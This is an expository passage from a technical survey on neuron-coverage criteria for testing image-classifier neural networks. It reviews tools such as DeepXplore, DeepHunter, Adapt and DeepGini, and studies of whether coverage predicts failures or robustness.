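J(x) = Σ F_k(x)[c], summed over the networks k ≠ j, − λ₁·F_j(x)[c] + λ₂·f_n(x)

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of the chosen neuron. The sum keeps the other networks on the original class, and the λ₁ term pushes network j away from it. The last term pushes the inactive neuron's output towards its threshold. With λ₂ = 0, DeepXplore searches only for disagreement.

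This example applies the search to the toy network and a copy with the constant 0.25 in place of 0.15. It uses margins instead of probabilities, with λ₁ = 2, λ₂ = 1, s = 0.05 and an activation threshold of 0.2. At the seed (0.5, 0.5), h3 is 0.1, so it is inactive. If the search picks the original network as j and h3 as the neuron, the gradient is (−2, 2) and the first step leads to (0.4, 0.6). The gradient there is (2, 2), and the second step leads to (0.5, 0.7). At this point h3 has risen to 0.3, and the original network outputs B while its copy still outputs A, so DeepXplore saves the input.

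With λ₁ = 1, the slopes of the two margins would cancel exactly, and the search for disagreement would have no direction to follow. Real networks are rarely that alike, but it is still hard to find inputs on which similar networks disagree. Pei and colleagues trained pairs of LeNet-1 networks on slightly different data. They found no disagreement within 1,000 steps when the training sets differed by one image, but needed only 257 steps on average when the sets differed by 10,000 images.

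The gradient of the coverage term can also be zero. With a threshold of 0, the only inactive neuron at the toy seed is h2, and its slope there is zero, so the term has no effect at any value of λ₂. At this threshold, every inactive ReLU neuron outputs 0 and therefore has zero slope. Such a neuron can switch on only if the other terms happen to move the input far enough.

DeepXplore limits changes with constraints suited to each kind of data rather than with a perturbation budget. For images, Pei and colleagues allowed one of three changes: making the whole picture brighter or darker, covering part of it with a rectangle, or adding small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. To keep Android apps working, they let the search add entries to the manifest, the file that lists an app's permissions and components, but not remove any. The resulting inputs can differ visibly from their seeds,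 so they are not necessarily adversarial failures in the sense used for PGD.

Starting from 2,000 seeds, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each of 15 networks, at about one per second on a laptop. A disagreement does not show which network is wrong, so Pei and colleagues labelled inputs by majority vote among three networks. This saves human work but gives a wrong label whenever most of the networks share an error. Adding 100 inputs labelled this way to the training data of three digit classifiers still raised accuracy by 1 to 3% more than adding random or FGSM inputs did.

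### More coverage, but more diversity?

DeepXplore's inputs covered 34.4% more neurons on average than random test inputs and 33.2% more than FGSM inputs, with each set 1% of the size of the original test set. DeepXplore was the only one of the three methods designed to raise coverage, so the result shows that its search succeeds in doing so, but not that covering more neurons led to finding more errors.

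A more telling experiment switched the coverage term off and on. Pei and colleagues ran it three times on MNIST with 2,000 seeds, an activation threshold of 0.25, and λ₂ set to 0 or 1:

| Trial | Diversity, off → on | Neuron coverage, off → on | Disagreements, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9 → 283.3 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 194.6 → 253.2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 170.8 → 182.7 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 |

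The coverage term raised coverage by little more than a percentage point and cut the number of disagreements by 10 to 14%. Pei and colleagues consider this worthwhile because diversity rose by 7 to 30%. They argue that the number of failures is a poor measure of a test set, since tiny changes to one failing image can produce many more failures with the same underlying cause.

That objection to counting is sound, but their measure of diversity is also flawed. It adds up the absolute changes to all pixels between each generated image and its seed, then averages the totals across images. Because it never compares one failure with another, a hundred near-identical failures far from the seed would score higher than a hundred varied ones close to it.

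The problem is worse in this experiment because it allowed only changes in brightness. Every generated image is a lighter or darker copy of its seed, so its distance from the seed mostly measures how much the brightness changed. The higher scores therefore show that the coverage term moved images further from their seeds, but not necessarily that it found more kinds of failure. Counting the different wrong classes would have tested that more directly.

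Timing results also suggest that the coverage term slows the search for errors. Pei and colleagues measured how long DeepXplore took to find a first disagreement with the coverage weight λ₂ set to 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. The search was fastest at 0.5 on all five data sets.

### Fuzzing with coverage as a filter

Fuzzing, an older technique from software testing, feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs and watches for failures. DeepHunter, a tool from 2019, applies it to image classifiers. Based on the account in Guo and colleagues, its loop runs as follows:

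1. Draw an initial set of seeds at random from the available images.
2. Pick a seed. DeepHunter favours seeds that it has used less often, but keeps a minimum chance of picking any of them.
3. Transform the image in a way that should leave its label unchanged.
4. Check that the result is still valid, meaning within a set distance of the original seed.
5. Run the network on it and save the image as a failure if the answer is wrong.
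6. If the image raised coverage, add it to the seeds. Return to instruction 2 until the time runs out.

A failure counts whether or not it raises coverage. Coverage only determines which images the fuzzer changes further, so it can steer the search away from failures as well as towards them. Suppose a fuzzer starts from the toy seed (0.5, 0.5) and measures neuron coverage at a threshold of 0. Changing the seed to (0.5, 0.6) lowers the margin from 0.15 to 0.05, most of the way to a wrong answer, but activates no new neuron, so the fuzzer drops it. Changing the seed to (0.3, 0.5) activates h2, so the fuzzer keeps it, even though this raises the margin to 0.35.

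A finer criterion, such as k-multisection coverage, reduces this problem. With the 0.07-wide sections used earlier for h3, the move to (0.5, 0.6) takes h3 from the second section to the third, so the fuzzer would keep that point and could reach the wedge from it.

Fuzzing and gradient-based generation differ mainly in how they choose the next change. A fuzzer applies a transformation and checks the result, so it needs no gradients and can use operations that have no useful gradient. DeepXplore computes a direction for each change, which requires a backward pass at every step but wastes fewer attempts. Each fuzzing attempt takes little computation, but whether enough of them succeed depends on how common failures are among the transformed images. Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise seldom produces adversarial failures, which suggests that an undirected search will do badly when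 the allowed changes are small.

### Learning which neurons to push

A gradient-based generator that tries to increase neuron coverage has to choose which neurons to activate. DeepXplore picks at random from those that are still inactive. DLFuzz, a 2018 tool that needs only one network, offers four fixed rules, such as choosing the neurons that inputs have activated most often or those with the largest weights. Lee, Cha and colleagues found in *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* (2020) that none of these rules worked well on every network. Their tool, Adapt, learns a selection rule during the test.

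Adapt describes each neuron by 29 yes-or-no features, such as whether the neuron lies in the last quarter of the layers, whether its weights are among the largest tenth, and whether any input has activated it yet. A strategy is a list of 29 numbers between −1 and 1, one per feature. A neuron's score is the sum of the numbers for the features it has. Adapt takes the ten neurons with the highest scores and follows the gradient of their summed outputs for three steps. It keeps an input if it covers something new and stays within a distance limit.

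Adapt learns by a process like selective breeding. It starts with 100 random strategies and records what each one covers. From the latest 300 records, it selects 50 strategies that covered the most, jointly or individually. It then makes 100 new strategies by mixing the numbers of two selected ones and adding a little random noise each time. The cycle repeats until time runs out. Any failures are a by-product of raising neuron outputs, because no part of the search aims for a wrong answer.

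Lee and colleagues tested two MNIST networks with 20 seeds and ten minutes per seed, and two ImageNet networks with ten seeds and an hour per seed. To compare the rules directly, they put DeepXplore's rule and DLFuzz's into the same single-network search and used labels to detect failures. On VGG-19, Adapt reached 67.8% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25, and the next best method reached 49.5%. The failures on VGG-19 were as follows:

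| Neurons that the search pushed | Failures per photo | Different wrong labels, all photos | Photos with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt's learned choice | 5,301 | 265 | 10 of 10 |
| Three DLFuzz rules in rotation | 2,131 | 100 | 9 of 10 |
| Random neurons | 1,135 | 56 | 6 of 10 |
| Inactive neurons, as in DeepXplore | 695 | 25 | 5 of 10 |
| Most often activated neurons (DLFuzz) | 4,713 | 9 | 8 of 10 |

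The last row supports Pei and colleagues' warning about counting failures. Repeatedly pushing the same busy neurons produced thousands of failing images per photo but only nine different wrong labels. The rows above it are sorted by number of wrong labels, and Lee and colleagues report that sorting by coverage gives the same order. They conclude that coverage correlates with the variety of wrong labels and not with the number of failures.

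This is better evidence on diversity than distance from the seed is, but it comes from ranking a handful of methods. The pattern is also less clear on LeNet-4, where DeepXplore's rule had the second-highest neuron coverage but found 30 failures per seed and 26 wrong labels, while random neurons gave 192 failures per seed and 38 wrong labels.

When neuron coverage guided the search, choosing neurons at random produced more failures than choosing inactive ones on all four networks. This may be partly because a switched-off ReLU has zero gradient, so trying to activate it doesn't change the input. On VGG-19, Adapt also learned to avoid inactive neurons. "Never activated" was among the three features it avoided most, even though its only goal was to cover new neurons.

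Lee and colleagues also ran TensorFuzz, which mutates inputs without using gradients. It found no failures on any of the four networks, although on LeNet-4 it tried about 75,000 changes per seed, more than twice as many as Adapt. The distance limit was tight, and a fuzzer that allowed larger transformations might have done better. But under the same limit, following the gradients of randomly chosen neurons found failures for most seeds on the small networks and about half the seeds on the large ones.

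### Choosing which inputs to label

Selection is meant for a tester who has a large pool of real images but only enough money to label a few of them. Running the network on the whole pool takes little compute, so the tester can use the network's outputs to decide which images people should label first. The failures found this way are ordinary misclassifications, which need not be close to any input the network classifies correctly.

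Software engineers have long used two methods to rank tests by code coverage, and both also apply to neuron coverage. Ranking by total coverage orders inputs by how many neurons each one covers, from most to fewest. Ranking by added coverage repeatedly picks the input that covers the most neurons not covered by earlier picks.

Suppose the pool for the toy network consists of (0.5, 0.5), (0.3, 0.5), (0.5, 0.35) and the failure (0.5, 0.7), with a threshold of 0. Ranking by total coverage puts (0.5, 0.35) last because it covers one neuron, while the other three inputs tie at two each. A tester who ranks by added coverage and starts with (0.5, 0.5) takes (0.3, 0.5) next because it adds h2. Coverage is then complete, so the failure ties with the remaining input.

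Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed ignoring the inside of the network and ranking inputs by how unsure its answer is. If the network gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N classes, the score is

ξ = 1 − (p₁² + … + p_N²)

This is the chance that two classes drawn at random from those probabilities differ. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.5, and 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18. With only two classes, the ranking puts the inputs closest to the boundary first. In the toy pool, the failure ranks first because its margin is −0.05 and the other three inputs have margins of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35.

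Uncertainty ranking misses confident mistakes. If a network gives a wrong class a probability of 0.99, the score is about 0.02 and the input goes to the bottom of the list. How much this matters depends on how many of the network's errors are confident.

### Coverage ranking against uncertainty

Feng and colleagues compared the rankings on eight combinations of network and data set. They scored each by how early the misclassified inputs appear, on a scale where 1 means that they all come first and 0 that they all come last. A random order scores about 0.5. These are results for LeNet-5 on the 10,000 MNIST test images, with coverage ranked by added coverage:

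| Ranking | Images needed to reach maximum coverage | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | not applicable | 0.984 | 0.45 s |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 1 | 0.638 | 2 s |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 22 | 0.384 | 4 s |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 86 | 0.023 | 11 s |
| K-multisection coverage, k = 1,000 | 8,814 | 0.599 | 34,045 s |

For plain neuron coverage, ranking by total coverage scored 0.638 and 0.385, almost the same as ranking by added coverage. Ranking by total coverage cannot work for top-k coverage, because every image covers the same number of neurons. The highest score for any coverage ranking was 0.658, from surprise coverage, which measures how unusual an input's neuron outputs are compared with those from training.

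Early saturation explains part of the failure. Once 22 images had covered everything that the pool could cover, added coverage could not rank the other 9,978. But k-multisection coverage kept increasing until the 8,814th image, and it still did only slightly better than chance. On this network, whether an image reached new sections of a neuron's range had little to do with whether it was misclassified.

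The score of 0.023 for top-1 coverage probably reflects a fixed order among tied images, so it shows little about top-k coverage itself. If ties fell in random order, as Feng and colleagues describe, a method that stops ranking images after the first 86 should score about 0.5. With 39,705 attacked images added to the pool, the score fell to 0.001, roughly what listing all the original images before all the attacked ones would give. A fixed order may have affected the other coverage scores too, but DeepGini's lead over chance doesn't depend on them.

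Feng and colleagues then tested whether the selected inputs were useful for retraining. They ranked attacked images, added the top-ranked 10% to the training data, and measured accuracy on other images from the same attacks. Across the eight combinations, accuracy averaged 96% with DeepGini's selection and 83 to 85% with the coverage rankings.

### Ranking by neuron sensitivity

A network's internal values may still be useful for selecting test inputs, despite the poor results for coverage. Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*, make a slightly altered copy of each input, for example by rotating or blurring it, and add up how much the neuron outputs change. If one neuron goes from 0.4 to 0.3 and another from 0.5 to 0.3, the score is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. They select the inputs with the highest scores first. To save time, they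 sum over only the 10% of neurons that respond most strongly to such changes.

Huang and colleagues built pools by applying seven kinds of mild transformation to the images of four data sets, and tested two networks on each. Selecting 5% of each pool gave these average shares of misclassified images over the eight combinations:

| Selection method | Misclassified among those selected |
|---|---|
| Neuron sensitivity | 74.2% |
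| DeepGini | 56.2% |
| K-multisection coverage | 26.7% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 25.3% |
| Random | 25.3% |

Neuron coverage did no better than random selection. Neuron sensitivity beat DeepGini on seven of the eight combinations and was half a point worse on the other. The comparison may favor neuron sensitivity, because the method probes each image with the same kinds of transformation used to create the pool. Neuron sensitivity also beat random selection on pools made with only one kind of transformation, but Huang and colleagues did not report DeepGini's results on those pools.

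Huang and colleagues also measured diversity by tracking the share of fault types found as the selection grew from 1% to 20% of the pool. A fault type is a pair of true class and wrong answer, such as a 4 read as a 9, so a ten-class problem has 90 possible types. Neuron coverage found fewer types than random selection on all eight combinations, DeepGini on two, and neuron sensitivity on none. The neuron coverage result counts against the idea that coverage compensates for finding fewer faults by finding more varied ones, at least when choosing from a fixed pool.

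### The University of Minnesota comparison

Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether coverage and uncertainty work better together. They trained three network designs on each of three tasks: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and predicting a car's steering angle from dashboard images. The pools held between 55,262 and 90,500 images. The classification pools mixed ordinary and corrupted images, and the steering images came from drives unlike those in the training data. None of the images came from an adversarial attack.

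For each criterion, they went through the pool in the same random order and kept an image only if it raised coverage, up to a limit of 10,000 images. They then repeated the procedure with the most uncertain images first. Without the limit, a criterion under which nearly every image raises coverage would yield the most failures just because its set was the largest.

No criterion that counts neuron activations without also using uncertainty did meaningfully better than random selection on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The reported share of failures is 0.1% to 3.7% for neuron coverage, against about 11% for random selection. These shares seem to be calculated by dividing the failures by all 10,000 images, although neuron coverage stopped accepting images long before that. Byun and colleagues note that neuron coverage found failures quickly at first. They explain that once the easy neurons are covered,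 only unusual inputs can add coverage, and unusual inputs fail more often. Neuron coverage may therefore select a small set with a high proportion of failures, then find no more images to add.

Coverage did better on some of the steering networks. Boundary coverage selects inputs that produce neuron outputs outside the training range. On one network, 35.4% of the inputs it selected were failures, compared with 17.4% of those selected at random. That makes sense for a pool that differs from the training data. But on another network, its failure rate was 15.5%, slightly lower than the 17.1% from random selection.

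Uncertainty had a much larger effect. Selecting the most uncertain images, with no coverage criterion, gave the highest share of failures on all nine networks. The share ranged from 24.5 to 43.3% for the image classifiers and from 55.7 to 78.3% for the steering networks. Adding a coverage criterion lowered the share every time. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, it fell from 43.3% to 41.4% with the finest k-multisection setting and to 16.3% with the best setting of neuron coverage.

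Some loss is expected, because selecting by coverage skips uncertain images that resemble earlier picks and takes less uncertain ones instead. The loss could be worthwhile if the remaining failures had more varied causes. Byun and colleagues tested this indirectly by retraining each network on 1,000 selected images. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, selecting by uncertainty alone gave 96.5% accuracy, and adding neuron coverage gave 97.0%. On the other five classifiers, adding any coverage criterion changed accuracy by 0.2 points or less.

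## Whether raising coverage finds more failures

Coverage could help a tester in three ways. Test sets with high coverage might contain more failures than equally large sets with low coverage. Adding coverage as a goal of a search might help it find more failures. Or coverage-guided tools might find kinds of failures that PGD misses. Any of these could be true without the others, and experiments that test them are easy to confuse.

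### Coverage as a predictor of failures

Larger test sets tend to have higher coverage whatever they contain, so comparisons like the one Ma and colleagues made by adding attacked images to a test set can't separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of size. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of this on a CIFAR-10 network. Five thousand ordinary images gave a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 attacked images raised it to 63.83%, and adding 5,000 other ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%.

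They then fixed the test set size at 1,000 inputs. For each of nine networks and up to four attacks, they built 500 test sets, each with a different random mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. If coverage predicts failures, sets with more attacked inputs should have higher coverage. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if coverage always rises with the number of attacked inputs, −1 if it always falls, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The table shows the range of correlations across attacks for each network.

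| Network | Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | Strong neuron activation coverage | Surprise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | −0.14 to 0.13 | 0.26 to 0.56 | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | −0.25 to 0.03 | −0.18 to 0.16 | −0.01 to 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | −0.36 to −0.25 | 0.06 to 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.71 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | −0.01 to 0.21 | −0.09 to 0.34 | −0.25 to −0.16 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 0.20 to 0.34 | −0.05 to 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.19 |
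| ResNet-50, ImageNet | −0.26 to 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.12 | −0.04 to 0.01 |
| Dave, driving | −0.86 to 0.19 | −0.65 to 0.53 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Chauffeur, driving | −0.06 to 0.27 | 0.16 to 0.81 | 0.71 to 0.99 |
| DeepSpeech, spoken words | −0.79 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

Neuron coverage is a poor predictor here. Its correlation never exceeds 0.34 and is negative in 17 of the 29 combinations of network and attack. The correlation of −0.86 comes from driving images with randomly changed lighting, where sets with more altered images covered fewer neurons.

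The attacks on the image classifiers included the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. Its correlations with neuron coverage lay between −0.25 and 0.25. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, its results match those of the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools a network, to within 0.01 under every criterion. Two independent draws of 500 random test sets would normally differ by more than that, so the two attacks may have shared test sets or random draws. If they did, the 29 combinations provide somewhat less independent evidence than their number suggests.

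Strong neuron activation coverage, which counts neurons pushed above their training range, did best among the criteria that count neurons. But its score of 0.72 on ResNet-20 came from FGSM, and the other three attacks gave scores between 0.06 and 0.14. Chen and colleagues point out that FGSM is not designed to keep its changes small, so its images lie further from ordinary data and push more neurons out of range. If so, the score depended more on how far the attack moved the images than on whether the network misclassified them.

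Surprise coverage has a much better record. It estimates how unusual each input's neuron outputs in one layer are for the predicted class, then divides the range of estimates into 1,000 sections and counts how many contain at least one test input. The correlations were moderate to very strong on five of the nine networks, but weak or negative on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to those networks' lower accuracy, since the estimate depends on a predicted class that is often wrong.

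The good results also depend on where the tester caps the range of surprise, and nobody has a rule for choosing the cap, which is meant to exclude inputs that are irrelevant to the task. Chen and colleagues had set it at the most surprising input. When they lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth, the LeNet-5 correlations fell from above 0.9 to between −0.23 and 0.08, and those for ResNet-20 fell to about −0.85. Most of the predictive power had apparently come from a small number of extreme inputs.

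All these sets contained attacked inputs. For sets of only ordinary inputs, no criterion had even a moderate correlation with the share of failures on any network. This is weaker evidence against the criteria than it sounds, because random sets of ordinary inputs differ little in how many failures they contain. For example, VGG-19 misclassifies about 35% of the ImageNet test photographs, so it fails on between 32% and 38% of nearly every random set of 1,000.

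The finer criteria for pairs of neurons did no better in the one case Chen and colleagues tried. On VGG-16, the correlation between sign-sign coverage and the share of C&W images was −0.54.

Failures can also appear without any rise in coverage. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) added PGD images to a test set ten at a time. Coverage climbed quickly and then levelled off, so the later failures barely raised it. They also adapted a gradient attack to limit the change in coverage, and it still succeeded almost 100% of the time on all eight of their networks. They don't say how tight the limit was, but the result agrees with the toy network, where the failure found by PGD activates the same neurons as the seed.

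The count of top-k patterns was the exception because it kept rising with every added image. But it rose just as fast when Yan and colleagues added unaltered seed images instead of attacked ones, so it was effectively a measure of how many images were added.

### Coverage and robustness

Some studies tested whether coverage is linked to a network's robustness, rather than to the number of failures in a test set. The largest, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019), trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and attacked each with FGSM, C&W and JSMA (which changes the few most influential pixels), but not PGD. It then retrained each network separately on the images from each attack, which brought the total to 100 networks.

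One study estimated robustness with the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, and the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest input change that could alter the network's answer. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant.

This comparison varies the network and keeps the test set the same. Usman and colleagues showed that coverage on a fixed test set depends heavily on the network's design, so a weak link with robustness is little evidence about whether a tester should prefer one test set to another. A second analysis, by Dong and colleagues, is more relevant to that choice. It compared the coverage gained by adding attacked images with the robustness gained by retraining on them, and found no correlation except a negative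 one for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10. However, the retraining used stored images rather than fresh attacks on the current weights, so robustness may have improved too little for any measure to correlate with it.

Yan and colleagues enlarged the training set of each network in ten steps, adding 250 coverage-raising images at a time, and retrained the network after each step. Coverage rose throughout, but the share of successful attacks and ten other measures of attack quality went up and down, and no coverage criterion had a correlation above 0.4 with any of them. However, 2,500 images are only about 4% of the MNIST training set, so a large change in robustness would have been surprising whatever the images covered. Networks also vary a little with each retraining, so their robustness was unlikely to rise steadily.

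### A coverage term inside the attack

The most direct way to find out whether coverage helps a search is to make the search pursue it. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) designed a term that raises coverage and added it to PGD and to C&W. For C&W, the attack then looks for the change δ that minimises

c·g(x + δ, y) + ‖δ‖∞ + λ·Σ div(out_l(x + δ), U), summed over the chosen layers l

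Here g falls as the network approaches a wrong answer, and c sets the weight of g relative to keeping the change small. The last term, which is new, measures how far the outputs of all neurons in a layer diverge from U, a perfectly even distribution. The divergence is 0 if all neurons respond equally and grows as a few of them dominate. Reducing it raises the outputs of less active neurons, some of which then pass the activation threshold. PGD maximises its loss, so the term has to be subtracted there.

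The toy network shows how the two goals can conflict. At the seed, the hidden outputs are 0.05, 0 and 0.1, their shares are 1/3, 0 and 2/3, and the divergence from an even split is 0.46. At the failure (0.5, 0.7), the outputs are 0.05, 0 and 0.3, the shares are 1/7, 0 and 6/7, and the divergence is 0.69. The loss is therefore 0.20 higher at the failure, but the divergence is 0.23 higher. With λ = 1, the combined score drops, so an attack using it would rank the correctly classified seed above the failure.

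Harel-Canada and colleagues tested four MNIST classifiers, two CIFAR-10 classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles. They generated each test suite from 100 starting images. Across suites, they varied the attack, the perturbation budget, the layer the new term acted on, and the term's weight λ, which was 0 or a power of ten from 1 to 100,000. This produced 2,095 suites and more than 200,000 images.

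The term raised coverage in most cases. At a threshold of 0.2, coverage was on average 17% higher than for the original images, with gains ranging from 4% on one CIFAR-10 network to 55% on one MNIST network. On one steering network, coverage fell at the two highest thresholds.

Testing eight networks with two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 correlations between coverage and attack success. Only two were strongly positive (at least 0.7). Both came from the same MNIST network under C&W, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0, that network and attack gave a correlation of −0.67. Under PGD, no correlation exceeded 0.58, and the average across networks was between −0.08 and 0.10 at every threshold.

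The results varied more than "two out of 64" suggests. Thirty-three correlations were negative, 23 were positive, and eight had no value. One CIFAR-10 network had five correlations between 0.52 and 0.59, which were too low to count as strong but are hardly evidence that coverage is useless. The sign depended on the network and the threshold, so a tester couldn't know in advance whether a correlation would be positive or negative.

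The effect of λ was more regular. Average attack success across the suites was as follows:

| Weight λ of the coverage term | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

This fall may be due more to the size of λ than to coverage itself. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so at λ = 100,000 the coverage term probably decides nearly every sign, and the attack hardly optimizes for errors any more. Almost any second objective with that much weight would have a similar effect. 35% of the images still failed, perhaps partly because the perturbation budgets were large. They ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 for PGD, which on CIFAR-10 is three to ten times the usual 8/255.

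The results at low weights are more informative. If extra coverage led the search to failures, a light weight should have helped, or at least done little harm. Instead, success lost 12 of its 30 points between λ = 0 and λ = 1. But no weights in between were tested, and whether 1 is a light weight depends on the size of the attack's loss. In the toy network, 1 is already too heavy. A control term with the same weight, but which pushed neurons in directions unrelated to coverage, would separate the explanations. If success fell as far with the control, the whole drop could be explained by the attack having to optimize a second objective.

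The correlations have a related problem, because the settings affect both coverage and success. A larger λ raises coverage and lowers success, which creates a negative correlation. A larger perturbation budget gives the attack more freedom and may raise both, which would create a positive correlation. Pooling suites with different settings mixes these effects.

The experiment shows that adding this coverage term to PGD has a drawback, as DeepXplore's coverage term did, but it doesn't show that covering more neurons makes a test set worse. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their finding as a lack of correlation and say they do not claim that neuron coverage is useless.

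Pei and colleagues thought more varied failures justified this drawback. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested one form of variety, how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. Of 64 correlations between this evenness and coverage, 3 were strong and positive, and 21 were negative. They explain that some classes activate more neurons than others, so raising coverage steers images towards those classes. By contrast, Lee and colleagues had found that higher coverage went with more kinds of wrong label, perhaps because Adapt increases the activation of a few selected neurons instead of evening out activation across a whole layer.

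Higher coverage was also associated with less realistic images in 44 of the 64 correlations between coverage and two automatic measures of realism.

### DeepHunter against PGD

Yan and colleagues compared PGD with DeepHunter, the fuzzer that transforms images and reuses as seeds those that raise coverage. They generated 1,000 images with each method for each of eight networks. Three of these read house numbers from street photographs in the SVHN data set.

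| Network | DeepHunter success | PGD success | Average ℓ∞ distance, DeepHunter | Average ℓ∞ distance, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 92.5% | 100% | 0.986 | 0.3 |
| LeNet-4, MNIST | 90.0% | 100% | 0.983 | 0.3 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 84.3% | 100% | 0.963 | 0.3 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 88.7% | 3.114 | 0.031 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 99.8% | 3.242 | 0.031 |
| SADL-1, SVHN | 61.7% | 100% | 0.689 | 0.031 |
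| SADL-2, SVHN | 92.4% | 99.9% | 0.714 | 0.031 |
| SADL-3, SVHN | 64.4% | 100% | 0.675 | 0.031 |

PGD did better than DeepHunter on seven of the eight networks, with much smaller changes to the images. Yan and colleagues write that they limited both methods to a fifth of the pixel range, but DeepHunter's average distances are all far above that. On CIFAR-10 they exceed 1, which is impossible for pixels between 0 and 1, so those figures must be on some other scale. If PGD's 0.031 is on that scale too, its real budget may have been well below 8/255. That could explain PGD's unusually poor result on VGG-16, since PGD at 8/255 normally fools a network with ordinary training on almost every image.

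The ℓ∞ distance is also a poor way to compare these methods. DeepHunter can shift, rotate, shear and rescale an image, as well as change its brightness, contrast, blur and noise. Shifting a handwritten digit by one pixel turns some black pixels white, which gives an ℓ∞ distance close to 1 even though the digit is still readable. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this but use the measure because both tools use it to decide which images are valid.

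DeepHunter could make changes far outside PGD's budget, but only with a handful of operations, whereas PGD could set every pixel separately within a narrow range. A higher success rate for PGD shows that following gradients within a small budget finds failures more reliably than trying transformations within a loose one.

This comparison provides almost no evidence about the effect of coverage, though, because DeepHunter also differs from PGD in its transformations, its lack of gradients and its distance limit. Without coverage feedback, DeepHunter might have done better or worse.

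Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison with more networks, the EuroSAT set of satellite images, and FGSM as a second gradient attack. The gradient attacks again had significantly higher success rates (p < 0.001, meaning chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in a thousand times). They also tested two versions of DeepHunter, one limited to changing contrast, brightness, individual pixel values and noise, which they call differentiable changes, and another limited to shifting, rescaling, shearing, rotating and blurring. The first version did not have a significantly higher success rate than the second (p = 0.45), so there was no evidence that the geometric changes had lowered DeepHunter's success rate.

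### The same search with and without coverage

To isolate coverage, an experiment has to keep the transformations fixed and change only whether coverage decides which inputs to keep. Yang and colleagues did this for retraining. They split the training images into parts and, for each part in turn:

1. Transformed the images at random, in the way DeepHunter does.
2. Kept the images that the current network got wrong and that raised coverage.
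3. Added them to the training data, retrained the network, and went on to the next part with the new network.

They then ran the same loop but kept only failures that did *not* raise coverage. If coverage identifies the more valuable failures, the first loop should produce better networks. The networks from the two loops did not differ significantly on any of 11 measures, including the share of successful attacks (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487).

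This is better evidence on coverage than any comparison with PGD, because both loops used failures from the same transformations. A p-value of 0.079 doesn't prove there was no difference, and Yang and colleagues don't report how large the differences were. The comparison could have missed a small benefit from coverage, but probably not a large one.

*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022) reports a similar comparison on a harder task. YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around objects, was used to find people in photographs of crowds. Its output for a whole photograph isn't simply right or wrong, so the paper uses average precision, a score for how well the boxes match the real people. An altered photograph counted as a bug if its score was at most 60% of the original's, or at most 30% in a stricter version.

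Two retrained detectors learned from all the bugs found by natural transformations such as changes in contrast, sharpness and size. Eight others learned only from bugs that also passed a coverage condition. The researchers did the same with photographs altered by Daedalus, an attack that makes a detector report a mass of false boxes. The table gives the average improvement over the original detector, as a percentage of its score:

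| Bugs used for retraining | Tested on | With coverage condition | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural transformations | Original photographs | 26.29% | 25.93% |
| Natural transformations | Attacked photographs | 60.25% | 63.46% |
| Natural transformations | Corrupted photographs | 36.71% | 39.34% |
| Daedalus attack | Original photographs | 26.35% | 27.16% |
| Daedalus attack | Attacked photographs | 63.50% | 67.19% |
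| Daedalus attack | Corrupted photographs | 35.93% | 36.38% |

The detectors trained without the coverage condition improved slightly more in five of the six rows, but that isn't enough to say that coverage did harm. The two detectors behind the 63.46% differ by ten points, three times the gap in that row. The coverage condition is also an extra requirement, so it can only reduce the number of bugs that a given set of photographs yields, and less training data could explain a small loss.

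The condition was also a weak version of coverage guidance. Pavlitskaya and colleagues compared each altered photograph's coverage with that of its original, but an altered photograph can activate more neurons than its original without activating any that earlier photographs had missed. Yang and colleagues measured coverage over the whole accumulated set, as coverage-guided tools normally do, and also found no benefit.

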